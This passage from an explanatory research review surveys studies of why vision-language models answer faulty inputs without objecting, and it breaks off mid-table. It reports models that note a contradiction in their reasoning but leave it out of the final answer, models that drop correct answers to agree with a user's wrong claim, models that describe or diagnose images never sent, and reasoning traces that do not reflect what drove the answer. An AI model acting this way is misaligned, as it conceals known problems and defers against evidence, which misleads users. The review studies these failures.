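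GPT-4o's results on contradictions are harder to reconcile. Its reasoning scored 37.5 points higher than its answers, so it must have addressed at least 37.5% of the contradictions, more than the 28.7% the model recognised when asked directly. One possible reason is that a model has to read both the title and the specification table to find the lipstick's brand, so it comes across both names. A general question about contradictions doesn't specify which statements to compare. The explicit test therefore seems to underestimate what GPT-4o could detect, although the model missed many contradictions in both tests.

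The layout of the reply may also have created part of the gap. In the plain implicit test, which didn't ask for separate blocks, 35.4% of GPT-4o's replies dealt with the fault. When the model had to divide its reply into a reasoning block and a final answer, the final answer scored half as high as the plain reply had, while the reasoning block scored slightly higher. The request to divide the reply may simply have moved the objection into the reasoning block, where someone who read the whole reply would still have seen it.

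### How often reasoning models drop a fault

Reasoning models avoid some of this problem because they normally write a trace before the reply. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 faulty inputs and compared the traces and replies of five reasoning models among them.

The researchers started from exam-style questions in nine subjects, including mathematics, chemistry and medicine, and inserted 12 kinds of faults. They rewrote the text with language models and damaged or edited images with other tools. Two models and then graduate students checked that each fault was real and made the question unanswerable. About a quarter of the 12,000 candidates passed.

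A model gets credit for detection only if it explicitly states that something is wrong with the input. If it silently corrects the error and answers the corrected question, the reply counts as a miss. Three judge models grade the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 180 questions, their verdicts matched the majority view of three people 88% of the time.

On average, the 14 models reported 33% of the faults. For the five reasoning models, the table compares each model's reasoning trace with its final answer. The last column is calculated from the other three.

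| Model | Noted in the reasoning (%) | Reported in the answer (%) | Noted faults missing from the answer (%) | Unreported faults that the reasoning had noted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51 | 37 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 | 32 | 37 | 26 |
| GLM-4.6V | 42 | 16 | 63 | 32 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 44 | 15 | 68 | 35 |
| Average | 47 | 28 | 46 | 29 |

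Li and colleagues call this difference the consistency gap. On average, 46% of the faults that a model noted in its reasoning were missing from its answer. The five models noted similar shares of the faults, between 42% and 51%, but reported between 15% and 40%. They differ mainly in how often they report the faults they note.

However, this gap explains only a minority of the misses. Out of 100 faulty inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted 51 faults in its reasoning and left about 14 of those out of its answer. But it failed to report 60 faults in total, so about three quarters of the faults it missed didn't appear in its reasoning either. Even for Doubao, which left out the most faults it had noted, the share was about two thirds. As far as reasoning traces can show, forced compliance is common in these models but isn't the main reason they fail to report faults.

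In one example, a question gives a chocolate company's direct labour cost as $35,000, but the table in the image gives it as $25,000. The question asks for the conversion cost, which is direct labour plus factory overheads. In its trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted the discrepancy and decided to use $35,000 because the question stated it explicitly. Its total matched none of the four options, so it tried the table's figure, then left out a salary it had counted as an overhead. Without the salary, the total was $82,000 using the question's figure and $72,000 using the table's, and both were among the options. It chose $82,000, again because the question gave $35,000. Its reply described the $35,000 as "stated in the problem" but didn't mention that the table gave a different figure.

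This is a clear case of forced compliance. The trace contains a choice between two figures and no sign of an attempt to mislead the user. Leaving that choice out of the reply still matters, because a reader wouldn't learn that the answer depended on it.

### Faults that models report most often

The share of faults reported, averaged across all 14 models, varies greatly with the kind of fault. The table gives these averages, with four models for comparison. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

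| Fault | Average of 14 (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) | Qwen3-VL-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asks for something unknowable | 71.4 | 69.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 98.3 |
| Image from an unrelated subject | 56.9 | 83.3 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 93.0 |
| Image left out | 46.0 | 28.7 | 70.7 | 47.0 | 71.0 |
| Contradiction within the text | 39.0 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 17.9 | 83.1 |
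| Contradiction between text and image | 30.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 66.9 |
| Contradiction between two images | 12.4 | 20.8 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 34.7 |

The models most often reported faults that prevented them from answering, such as a request for the random seed behind a published graph. They reported contradictions less often. A model can still answer when two statements contradict each other by choosing one of them.

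On average, the models reported only 39% of the contradictions within the text, and GPT-5.1 reported 18%. Finding these contradictions doesn't depend on the image, so poor visual perception can't explain the misses. The models may not have compared the conflicting statements, or may have noticed the contradiction and answered anyway. A similar failure may explain many of the unreported conflicts between text and image.

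Perception probably matters more for contradictions between two images. The researchers made the second image by editing a detail of the first, so a model has to find the difference before it can report the contradiction. Models also did badly at finding small differences between images in VDiff-Bench, where they were instructed to look for them.

When instructed to report conflicts in CLASH, GPT-5 caught most of them and Qwen3-VL-30B caught few. In MMPCBench, which gave no such instruction, Qwen3-VL-30B reported 57% of the conflicts between text and image, and GPT-5.1 reported 11%. The materials differ, and GPT-5.1 is not the same model as GPT-5, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the large reversal suggests that OpenAI's models could find many such conflicts but seldom mentioned them unless asked.

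The Qwen3-VL models' advantage may come partly from where their reasoning appears. The researchers tested the "Instruct" versions, which have no separate reasoning trace. Any working they do is in the reply, so the user sees any conflict they mention along the way. A model with a separate trace has to mention the conflict again in its reply. The Qwen models also objected to many more inputs that had nothing wrong with them, so their high scores come partly from being more ready to object.

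Li and colleagues found that models from the same family reported faults at similar rates, whatever their size. The three Qwen3-VL models reported 53% to 60% of all faults, and the three Gemma 3 models 19% to 27%. These results, like Hong and Quan's for blank images, are consistent with the tendency to answer anyway coming mainly from training.

### More damage, but no more objections

MMPCBench also includes 505 questions with a damaged image. The researchers found the regions with the most edges, which hold most of the visible detail, and blurred, pixelated or warped part of them. Light damage covered 20% to 30% of these regions, medium damage 40% to 50% and severe damage 70% to 80%.

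On average, models objected to 18.9% of lightly damaged images, 19.1% of moderately damaged ones and 18.9% of severely damaged ones. If they failed to mention damage because it fell below a perceptual threshold, meaning it was too slight to detect, they should have objected more often as it became more extensive. At first sight, this seems to rule out such a threshold.

The average combines models with different trends, though. The next table shows four of them, along with the judges' rating of how well each objection identified the real fault, from 0 (unrelated) to 2 (precise).

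| Model | Objections: light / medium / severe (%) | Accuracy of objections: light / medium / severe (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.0 / 11.0 / 19.8 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 1.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.3 / 8.7 / 14.8 | 1.88 / 1.93 / 1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 / 17.9 / 15.4 | 0.36 / 0.28 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.0 / 51.4 / 46.2 | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.85 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini objected more than twice as often to severe damage as to light damage. With 150 to 182 images at each level, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's objections also became much more accurate. These results are compatible with a threshold that varies from image to image, so that more images exceed it as the damage spreads. Gemini 3 Pro objected less often as the damage became more severe, but the decline is small enough to be due to chance.

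A more basic problem is that the judges who decide whether a reply counts as a detection don't know what the real fault is, so they can credit any objection. The accuracy ratings show that Gemini 3 Pro's objections to damaged images mostly had little to do with the damage. There is no reason to expect such objections to increase with the amount of damage, and counting them can hide a trend in the objections that are about the damage.

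The three levels also measure how much of the picture the researchers damaged, not how much the damage interfered with answering the question. They aimed to obscure the necessary detail even at the lightest level. If they succeeded, more damage elsewhere wouldn't make the question any less answerable, and a model that guesses from the text would guess just as readily at all three levels. The flat average is therefore poor evidence for or against a threshold. A better test would damage the same detail in one picture by increasing amounts and, at each step, ask the model the original question and whether the detail is legible.

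### When the user states a wrong answer

The pressure in these tests comes only from the instruction. A user can add to it by stating a belief about the picture, and a model may then agree with the user against the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. This can lead a model to deny something it had just reported correctly.

*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility with 2,003 questions about 751 images. Many of the images are deliberately difficult, with features such as camouflaged animals and confusing perspectives. Each question appears in a neutral form, with a correct hint, and with a wrong hint. In one example, Llama 3.2 11B and Janus-Pro 7B both count three soccer players in a photo. When the user's message suggests there are two, both models answer two.

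The neutral question makes this design useful. If a model counts three players without a hint, a perception error is unlikely to explain its later answer, because information from the image evidently reached its output. The correct hint provides a second check, because a model that just repeats hints will appear to improve when they are right, even though it is no better at interpreting the picture.

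Rahman and colleagues combine both effects in a measure called swing:

swing = |accuracy with correct hints − neutral accuracy| + |accuracy with wrong hints − neutral accuracy|

For example, a model that scores 60% on neutral questions, 75% with correct hints and 40% with wrong ones has a swing of 35 points. They also count "regressive sycophancy", the share of all questions that a model gets right in the neutral form and wrong after a wrong hint. A model that answers 30% of the neutral questions correctly can't score above 30% on this measure, even if every wrong hint changes its answer. The measure also counts wrong answers that differ from the hint, so it includes some ordinary variation between attempts.

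In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) also examined the models' reasoning. They tested five reasoning models on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photos with questions about racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly without pressure, then added a wrong answer in one of five ways. The user stated it, said they believed it, claimed to be absolutely convinced of it, appealed to authority, or appealed to what other people think. This claim came either with the question or in a second message after the model had answered.

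| Model | Followed a bare statement (%) | Followed a claim of conviction (%) | Average of all five (%) | Average when the claim came second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78.9 | 17.9 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 52.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 30.8 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

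When the claim came with the question, the bare statement "The answer is ..." had a stronger effect than the other wordings on every model except Mistral, which followed an appeal to other people slightly more often. For most models, a claim of absolute conviction had the weakest effect. A model may treat a bare statement as information supplied with the task, much as Claude used the labour cost in the chocolate question, and treat "I am convinced" as an opinion to check. The result would be odd if the models were giving way to social pressure, since a user who claims to be certain applies more pressure.

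The rates were highest for pathology images, but they may also be least informative there. These questions have yes-or-no answers, and without pressure the models got only about 53% to 66% of them right. Guessing would score about 50% if the two answers were equally common. Many of the correct answers could therefore have been lucky guesses, and a model that was only guessing isn't abandoning visual evidence when it accepts the user's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning yielded to the user's claim on 96% of these questions when the claim came second, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model had seen the relevant detail.

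### When the description of the picture changes

Islam and colleagues also looked for the point in each trace where the model first moved towards the user's answer. For clock faces, this shift nearly always came in the description of the image. In 86% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model, the model's reported reading of the clock had already moved towards the wrong time. With the photos about stereotypes, the models more often referred to the user's claim and deferred to it.

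The evidence from clocks is limited because no model answered more than 17 clock questions correctly without pressure, and one model answered only one. People also often disagreed about where a trace first went wrong. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory, but if the pattern holds, it makes perception and compliance harder to separate.

A wrong description is weak evidence that the encoder missed something, at least when the prompt has already suggested the wrong answer. Suppose a model counts five legs on a five-legged dog, the user insists there are four, and the model then describes a dog with four. The user's claim has changed what the model reports. When the picture comes before the claim, as it does in the two-message version, the claim can't alter the hidden states of the visual tokens in a model with the usual design, so the evidence of the fifth leg is still there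 when the model gives the wrong description.

In this experiment, the reasoning and the answer usually changed together. In at most 3.3% of any model's replies, the judges found that the model gave in to the user in its reasoning but still answered correctly. In at most 0.5%, sound reasoning led to the user's wrong answer. MMPCBench shows a large consistency gap, perhaps because the two studies classify traces differently. If a trace notes that the picture shows three players and then accepts the user's claim that there are two, Li and colleagues' judges could count it as noting the fault, while Islam and colleagues' judges would count it as giving in.

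### What a trace can and can't establish

Reasoning traces are useful evidence only if they are related to how the model reached its answer. Islam and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models often fail to mention the cues that determine their conclusions, and that hints from a user are among the cues they report least faithfully. A fault that is missing from the trace may therefore still have affected the model's hidden states, and MMPCBench's count of noted faults could be too low.

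The measure could also overstate how often models notice a fault and don't report it. A model may raise a mistaken doubt in its trace and then reject it. Because the detection judge isn't given the real fault, it can count that doubt as noticing one. Traces are usually longer than answers, so they have more chances to include some objection. If the model then rightly leaves the mistaken doubt out of its answer, the measure counts a failure to report a fault.

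Islam and colleagues tested more directly whether the reasoning affects the answer, using the three models that let them insert text into the reasoning. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and had it write only the final answer. The picture and the user's claim stayed the same. The answers became correct again for 79% of the mathematics questions, but for only 31% of the questions about pathology images.

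The mathematics result shows that the reasoning text can change the answer. It doesn't prove that a model's own reasoning normally determines its answer, because the inserted text already contained the worked solution and the model may have repeated it. The pathology result is closer to forced compliance, because most of these answers still followed the user even though the correct reasoning came immediately before them. But the researchers had selected the questions on which the models gave in most easily.

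### Attention, permission and reasonable answers

The gap between explicit and implicit tests could have either of two causes. Asking whether the frying pan is actually there gives the model permission to say no, but it also directs the model's attention to the pan. Yan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to pressure to comply, but o3's results on missing objects fit the attention explanation better, since its reasoning seldom mentioned the objects until it was asked about them.

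An instruction that permits objections without pointing to the fault would help to separate the effect of permission from the effect of pointing. Yan and colleagues' general instruction to be cautious comes close. It raised o3's implicit score by about 15 points, while the gap between the implicit and explicit tests was 52 points. The comparison isn't clean, because a cautious model may also examine the picture more carefully. Still, it suggests that permission alone accounts for only part of o3's gap.

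Some replies that count as failures are reasonable responses to the request. If the photo shows two laptops, the steps for shutting one down and putting it away apply to both. One MMPCBench category consists of prompts with all the text removed, leaving only an image. In 27% of these cases, models pointed out that the instruction was missing, but a user who sends only a picture may well want a description of it.

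A silent correction can be reasonable too. If someone asks which of the dog's four legs is raised, a correct reply is useful even if it doesn't mention the fifth leg. MMPCBench gives such a reply the same score as one that repeats the user's mistake. That makes sense for a test of whether models report faults, but it means a low score doesn't measure how often users receive a harmful answer.

These allowances don't cover every case. Instructions for picking up a pan that isn't there are useless to a person and could be dangerous if a robot follows them. Someone preparing accounts for the chocolate company needs to know that the two labour figures differ, whichever one the model used.

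## What the model's internal states show

A model's hidden states may contain information about a contradiction or visual anomaly that appears in neither its reasoning trace nor its answer. In open models, researchers can look for this information and change the hidden states to test whether the answer depends on them.

### True and false premises about film clips

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models that take video and sound as well as text. They collected 500 film clips of one to five minutes. A language model wrote four questions per clip, two about something visible and two about something audible. One question in each pair describes the scene correctly, and the other changes a single detail. The team checked all 2,000 questions against the clips.

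One clip shows a man in a maroon polo shirt and a woman in a red dress. The false-premise question describes the shirt as blue and asks the dress's colour. A model can answer "red" without checking the shirt, much as it can name the dog's raised leg without counting the legs. Every question offers two extra options, one for a wrong visual detail and one for a wrong audio detail, so a model that detects the false premise can report it.

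The table shows the results for five of the eight open models and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | True premises, answered correctly: visual / audio (%) | False premises, rejected: visual / audio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 / 71.4 | 6.6 / 0.0 |
| OLA | 71.0 / 71.6 | 6.8 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 / 69.0 | 16.0 / 0.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 / 66.6 | 16.2 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 / 46.6 | 72.8 / 23.6 |
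| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 / 53.8 | 94.0 / 48.6 |

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual premises and 6.6% of the false audio ones. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected many more, but they also objected to true premises, which lowered their scores on ordinary questions. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, Qwen3-Omni's visual rejections fell from 72.8% to 43.5%, while the other seven open models stayed below 14%.

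Competition between video and sound explains little of this. Without sound, three of the eight models rejected 5 to 6 percentage points more of the false visual premises, and the other five changed by less than 5 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried seven versions of the prompt. None solved the problem, although two asked directly whether the premise was accurate and another warned that it might be false. Forced compliance is therefore a less likely explanation here than for o3, which found most faults once Yan and colleagues asked about them.

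### What the probes found in the clips

To test whether the hidden states reflected the false premises, the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer to separate true premises from false ones. No probe was tested on a clip it had trained on. For visual premises, the best probe was right 76.5% to 86.0% of the time in seven of the open models.

In the eighth model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the best probe scored 99.3%, and the signal peaked at the second layer. The model rejected only 14% of the false visual premises, so a near-perfect score this early is probably a quirk of how it processes its input. Nguyen and colleagues exclude this result from their reported accuracy of "up to 86%".

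Even the 86% should be interpreted cautiously, because the question's wording partly predicts the answer. A classifier given only the question's text reached 73.4% for visual premises and 71.4% for audio ones. The language model that wrote the false details may have used certain words more often. The probes also had twice as many true premises as false ones, so a classifier that always answered "true" would be right about 67% of the time.

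The researchers tried to remove the text cues by subtracting the part of each hidden state that they could predict from the wording, then trained new probes on the rest. For visual premises, the probes for all seven models scored between 76.7% and 80.7%, 3 to 7 points above the text-only classifier. For audio premises, they all scored below it, so there is little evidence that the models' hidden states reflect a conflict with the sound.

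The margin of 3 to 7 points only roughly measures how much the video contributed. A language model represents wording in far more detail than the features the researchers subtracted, so some text cues probably remain. If none did, the probe's accuracy should be compared with chance, and the video's contribution would look larger. A cleaner control would be to train the same probe when the model is given the wrong clip, since any accuracy above chance would have to come from the text.

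Probe accuracy also doesn't match behaviour very well. Qwen3-Omni rejected more false premises than any other open model, but its probe for visual premises scored lowest before the text cues were removed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't show that the model has located the exact detail that is wrong.

A small part of the signal reaches the output. In the seven models that rarely objected, the objection was the second most probable option for 23.0% of the false premises and 15.2% of the matching true ones. Ranking the six options at random would give 16.7%. Using the probe's result to help choose the answer increased rejections, so the signal contains usable information. But the objection should have come second far more often if the models had registered most of the false details and only narrowly failed to object.

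### Replacing the picture with a black one

Hong and Quan avoid the problem of text cues by keeping the question the same and changing the picture. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, first with the real picture and then with a black one of the same size. They calculated three measures for each of the 9,000 cases.

The first, latent anomaly detection (LAD), measures whether the black picture makes the model more likely to say that something is wrong. The researchers prepared several sentences, such as "The image is completely black." For each sentence, S is the average log-probability per token:

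LAD = the largest value, across the prepared sentences, of S(sentence, black picture) − S(sentence, real picture)

If S rises from −5 to −2 for one sentence and rises less for the others, LAD is 3, which means each token of that sentence has become about 20 times as probable on average. The sentence may still be improbable, because LAD measures only the increase.

The visual necessity score (VNS) measures how much the picture changes the model's predictions. At each point in the reply, it compares the probability P of every possible next token w with the real picture and with the black one:

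VNS = sum over all tokens w of P(w, real) × log [P(w, real) ÷ P(w, black)]

The score is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Hong and Quan average it over the 30% of positions where the two sets differ most.

The competition score (CS) compares the model's own reply to the black picture with the prepared sentence that gained most from it:

CS = S(model's reply, black picture) − S(that sentence, black picture)

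LAD, VNS and the content of the reply sort each case into one of four modes.

| Mode | LAD | VNS | Reply to the black picture | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | 1.5 or less | Not used | Not used | 5.6 |
| Language shortcut | Above 1.5 | 1.0 or less | Not used | 18.6 |
| Visual sycophancy | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Answers the question | 28.1 |
| Robust refusal | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 | Refuses or says that the picture is blank | 47.8 |

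Earlier versions of the paper reported a very different result, 75.9% visual sycophancy and no refusals, because they treated a positive CS as the sign of sycophancy. A model's own reply is nearly always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when that reply is a refusal. CS was therefore positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached this step, and the old rule labelled 4,299 refusals as sycophancy. In the corrected version, Hong and Quan classify cases by the reply itself and use CS only to describe how strongly the model favours it.

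Visual sycophancy is the mode closest to forced compliance. Its 28.1% share depends partly on the chosen thresholds. Raising the VNS threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share from 35.8% to 14.7%. Some of these answers may also be reasonable, because more than a third of the questions ask whether an object is present, and "no" is literally true of a black picture.

"Perceptual blindness" is a misleading name for some of the cases it covers. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of the cases, yet a linear probe of the hidden states separated black pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, including Molmo2-4B. The encoder evidently passed the difference on to the language model. The probe's success is unsurprising, because a black picture changes almost the entire input. Hong and Quan conclude only that the hidden states register the missing picture.

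Two people read a sample of the replies without knowing how the measures had classified them. They agreed on 25 replies in the sycophancy mode, 20 of which gave no sign that the picture was blank. The sample is small, but it confirms that a reply can show no sign of a reaction that is measurable in the model's probabilities.

### Larger models and newer generations

Hong and Quan report that larger models make up answers more often than smaller ones of the same generation, and that a newer generation largely stops doing so. The second finding is much better supported. The table also includes a test with random noise instead of a black picture, but they did not report that result for the larger Llama model.

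| Model | Made-up answers, black picture (%) | Visual sycophancy, black picture (%) | Refusals, black picture (%) | Visual sycophancy, noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.4 | 48.0 | 16.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 25.5 | 46.9 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 40.1 | 55.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7 | 3.9 | 92.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 98.0 | 0.2 |

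The larger Llama model made up more answers than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL model made up slightly fewer. The share of the larger Qwen model's cases classed as sycophancy rose because fewer of its cases counted as language shortcuts. When the test used noise instead of a black picture, that share was far lower than the smaller model's. The researchers ran both of the largest models in a compressed form, which could have affected the results.

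Both Qwen3-VL models, by contrast, rarely made up answers when shown either kind of blank picture. Hong and Quan suggest that changes in training after the initial stage are responsible, but they can't separate the effects of these changes from those of other changes between model generations.

### Descriptions of images that were never sent

Hong and Quan tested only open models because their measures require the probability of every possible next token. For closed models, the evidence comes from the models' replies. In the Stanford University study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without attaching any. The developers of these models have since released newer ones.

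The test has 200 questions in 20 categories, from medical scans to street scenes. On average, the models confidently described a nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions like those evaluators often add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The rate seems to depend heavily on the question. In MMPCBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, pointed out that the image was missing in most such cases.

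Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were more common in total, including some that would need urgent treatment, such as heart attacks and skin cancer. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, it can be hard to verify that an image has reached a model inside a larger application, so a failed upload could produce such a diagnosis.

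These answers are not perception errors in the usual sense, because there was no image for the encoder to misread. They could still be forced compliance if the model registered that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions. They compared its scores when they didn't mention the missing image with its scores when they said the image was missing and told the model to guess. The model scored lower when told to guess in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in 5.

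The researchers suggest that the model works differently when it treats the image as present. If it had already registered that the image was missing, telling it so should have made little difference. But the instruction to guess may itself have made the model less careful, so the comparison doesn't settle whether it had.

Across six existing benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Part of this comes from chance, because one of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets about half right. A model that scores 80% on that benchmark with the images would keep more than 60% of that score by guessing.

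Removing the questions that models can answer without images better shows how much the images help. For MicroVQA, a microscopy test, the team kept only the 240 of 1,042 questions that three models had all answered incorrectly without the images. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of these correctly, compared with 61.5% of the full set. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The below-chance score suggests that the model often repeated the wrong answer it would have given without the image, as models also did with the rare scenes in ViSiP-Bench.

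### Estimating how many errors are utilisation failures

A blank picture can test whether a model registers that its visual input is missing, but not whether it encodes the detail a particular question requires. To estimate how often models encode the needed detail when they answer wrongly, Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photos.

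Their probe uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to rank all the words in the vocabulary. Suppose the question is what colour a traffic light is, and the light is red. For each visual token that covers the light, the probe calculates the share of other colour words that rank below "red". If "red" ranks above nine out of ten of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers combine these scores within each layer, and a simple classifier uses the results from all the layers to decide whether there is evidence of red.

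A second probe checks for evidence of the traffic light itself. Veikherman and colleagues count the evidence as encoded only if both probes detect it. The visual tokens come before the question, so their hidden states can't contain cues from its wording. This is an advantage over the probes in *Senses Wide Shut*.

The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These shares are estimates of how many errors were utilisation failures. But a probe can report evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound:

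lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) ÷ (the same share after adding noise to the object)

For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. The true share could be higher, because the probes may have wrongly found evidence in some of the others. To allow for this, the researchers added noise to the object and measured how often the probes then found no evidence. Their published bound implies that this happened in about 69% of the errors. If the probes detect missing evidence at least 69% of the time, the evidence was missing in at most 15.6 ÷ 69, or about 22.5%, of the errors. At least 77.5% were therefore utilisation failures. For Qwen, the figure is at least 61.0%.

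Making the object clearer by blurring its surroundings also gives an upper bound, but this bound is less informative because the blurring hardly changed how often the probes found evidence.

The lower bound depends on the probes detecting missing evidence at least as well in ordinary photos as in noisy ones, which may not be the case. If a hidden state represents a fire engine but not its colour, "red" might still rank highly because fire engines are usually red. Noise would remove this cue by making the fire engine itself harder to recognise, so the probes could detect missing evidence better in the noisy photo than in the original.

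Disagreements about labels could also raise the estimate. If the annotators called a table brown and the model called it tan, the probe might correctly find evidence for brown, and the researchers would count a defensible answer as a utilisation failure.

The estimates also cover only three attributes and two fairly small models. Colour and material are often visible across a whole object, whereas an extra finger may occupy only part of one visual token. The estimates therefore do not show that 70% to 84% of missed anomalies are utilisation failures.

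Another comparison suggests that models underuse what they perceive. In *MM-OPD*, Tong, Lou and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures with captions or with the computer code that draws them, and accuracy rose by 10.2 to 23.6 percentage points. They also found reasoning traces that stated the correct visual facts but then reasoned from incorrect ones. The rise in accuracy doesn't measure how often models underuse what they perceive, though, because code can supply exact values that a model would have to estimate from a chart.

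### Readable does not mean used

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and the model's later layers may use different combinations of them than the probe does, so the detected information may have no effect on the answer.

Activation patching can test whether a hidden state affects the answer. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* describes the usual procedure, which has three runs:

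1. In the clean run, the model answers a question about an intact picture, and the researchers store its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce the model's accuracy to chance.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one component's state with the stored version from the clean run.

They measure how far the model favours the correct answer over the wrong one in each run. The improvement that the patch brings is called its indirect effect:

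indirect effect = preference for the correct answer in the patched run − the same preference in the corrupted run

If the preference is 5 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the patch has restored 60% of what the noise removed, so the component carries information that the answer depends on. If the preference stayed at 0 in the patched run, restoring that component alone would not be enough to recover it, even if a probe could accurately read the information from that component.

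Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, used a variant of patching to study the wrong answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B gave when asked whether an object was present in a picture. Zhang first applied the logit lens to the last text token. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the errors, depending on the model, the correct answer was the top-ranked word in at least one middle layer.

Zhang then replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from a question the model had answered correctly. This changed the wrong answer to the right one in none of 50 pairs for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen and at most one of 50 for InternVL3 at any one layer and position. Zhang concludes that the answer readable from the hidden states does not determine the model's output.

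The readable signal may be weaker than it looks. Zhang reports that the correct answer was readable in at least 95% of the cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but in fewer than 5% of those where it wrongly answered "yes". The middle layers would produce this pattern if they favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed. The paper's counts for Qwen and InternVL3 are less uneven, so this explanation fits LLaVA best.

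The patching test has a more serious problem. Suppose a model wrongly answers "no" when asked whether a photo contains a dog. The correct answer is "yes", so Zhang takes the replacement state from a question whose correct answer is "no". The model answered that question correctly, so both runs end in "no". There is therefore no obvious reason why copying the state from one run to the other would change the answer to "yes", even if that state completely determines the answer.

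Zhang chose opposite answers to keep the replacement from simply carrying over its own answer. But with yes-or-no questions, this choice makes a near-zero result likely whether or not the states matter. The study also replaced the state at only one position at a time, while the evidence for an object may be spread over many visual tokens.

The one exception was an attention head in InternVL3. Replacing its output corrected the answer in 13 of 50 pairs, and in 16 of 50 in a second sample. But replacing it with random numbers also corrected 7 of the 50 pairs in the second sample, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model. The head directed only 0.3% of its attention to visual tokens, so it probably doesn't carry evidence directly from the picture.

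Other patching studies have found strong effects. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that replacing the hidden states of the whole input could change the answers of nine models. Replacing only the hidden states of the text tokens changed 0% to 2% of the answers. Replacing only those of the image tokens had nearly the full effect in the LLaVA models and 70% of it in Qwen2-VL. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that visual information reaches the answer along two routes, whose relative importance depends on the task. Zhang's null result therefore can't mean that hidden states from the picture generally have no effect on the answer.

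However, the patches in *Arbitration Failure* could only move a model away from the answer that matched the image, never towards it. They show that a model needs these states to give a visually correct answer, but not that the evidence readable during an error could have corrected that error.

Veikherman and colleagues strengthened attention from the text tokens to the visual tokens covering the relevant object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probes had found evidence in the model's internal states, compared with 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the model could use some of that evidence when attention was strengthened. But about three quarters of the errors with such evidence remained, and the method works only if someone has already marked the object's location.

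## Telling a perception error from forced compliance

When a model answers "The front left leg" to the question about the five-legged dog, anyone who can query it can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. With a large set of questions, they can also measure how well the model distinguishes faulty inputs from sound ones, and how readily it objects.

### Six checks for a single miss

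Each check needs a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and several runs, because answers vary.

| Check | With the five-legged dog | What the result permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|
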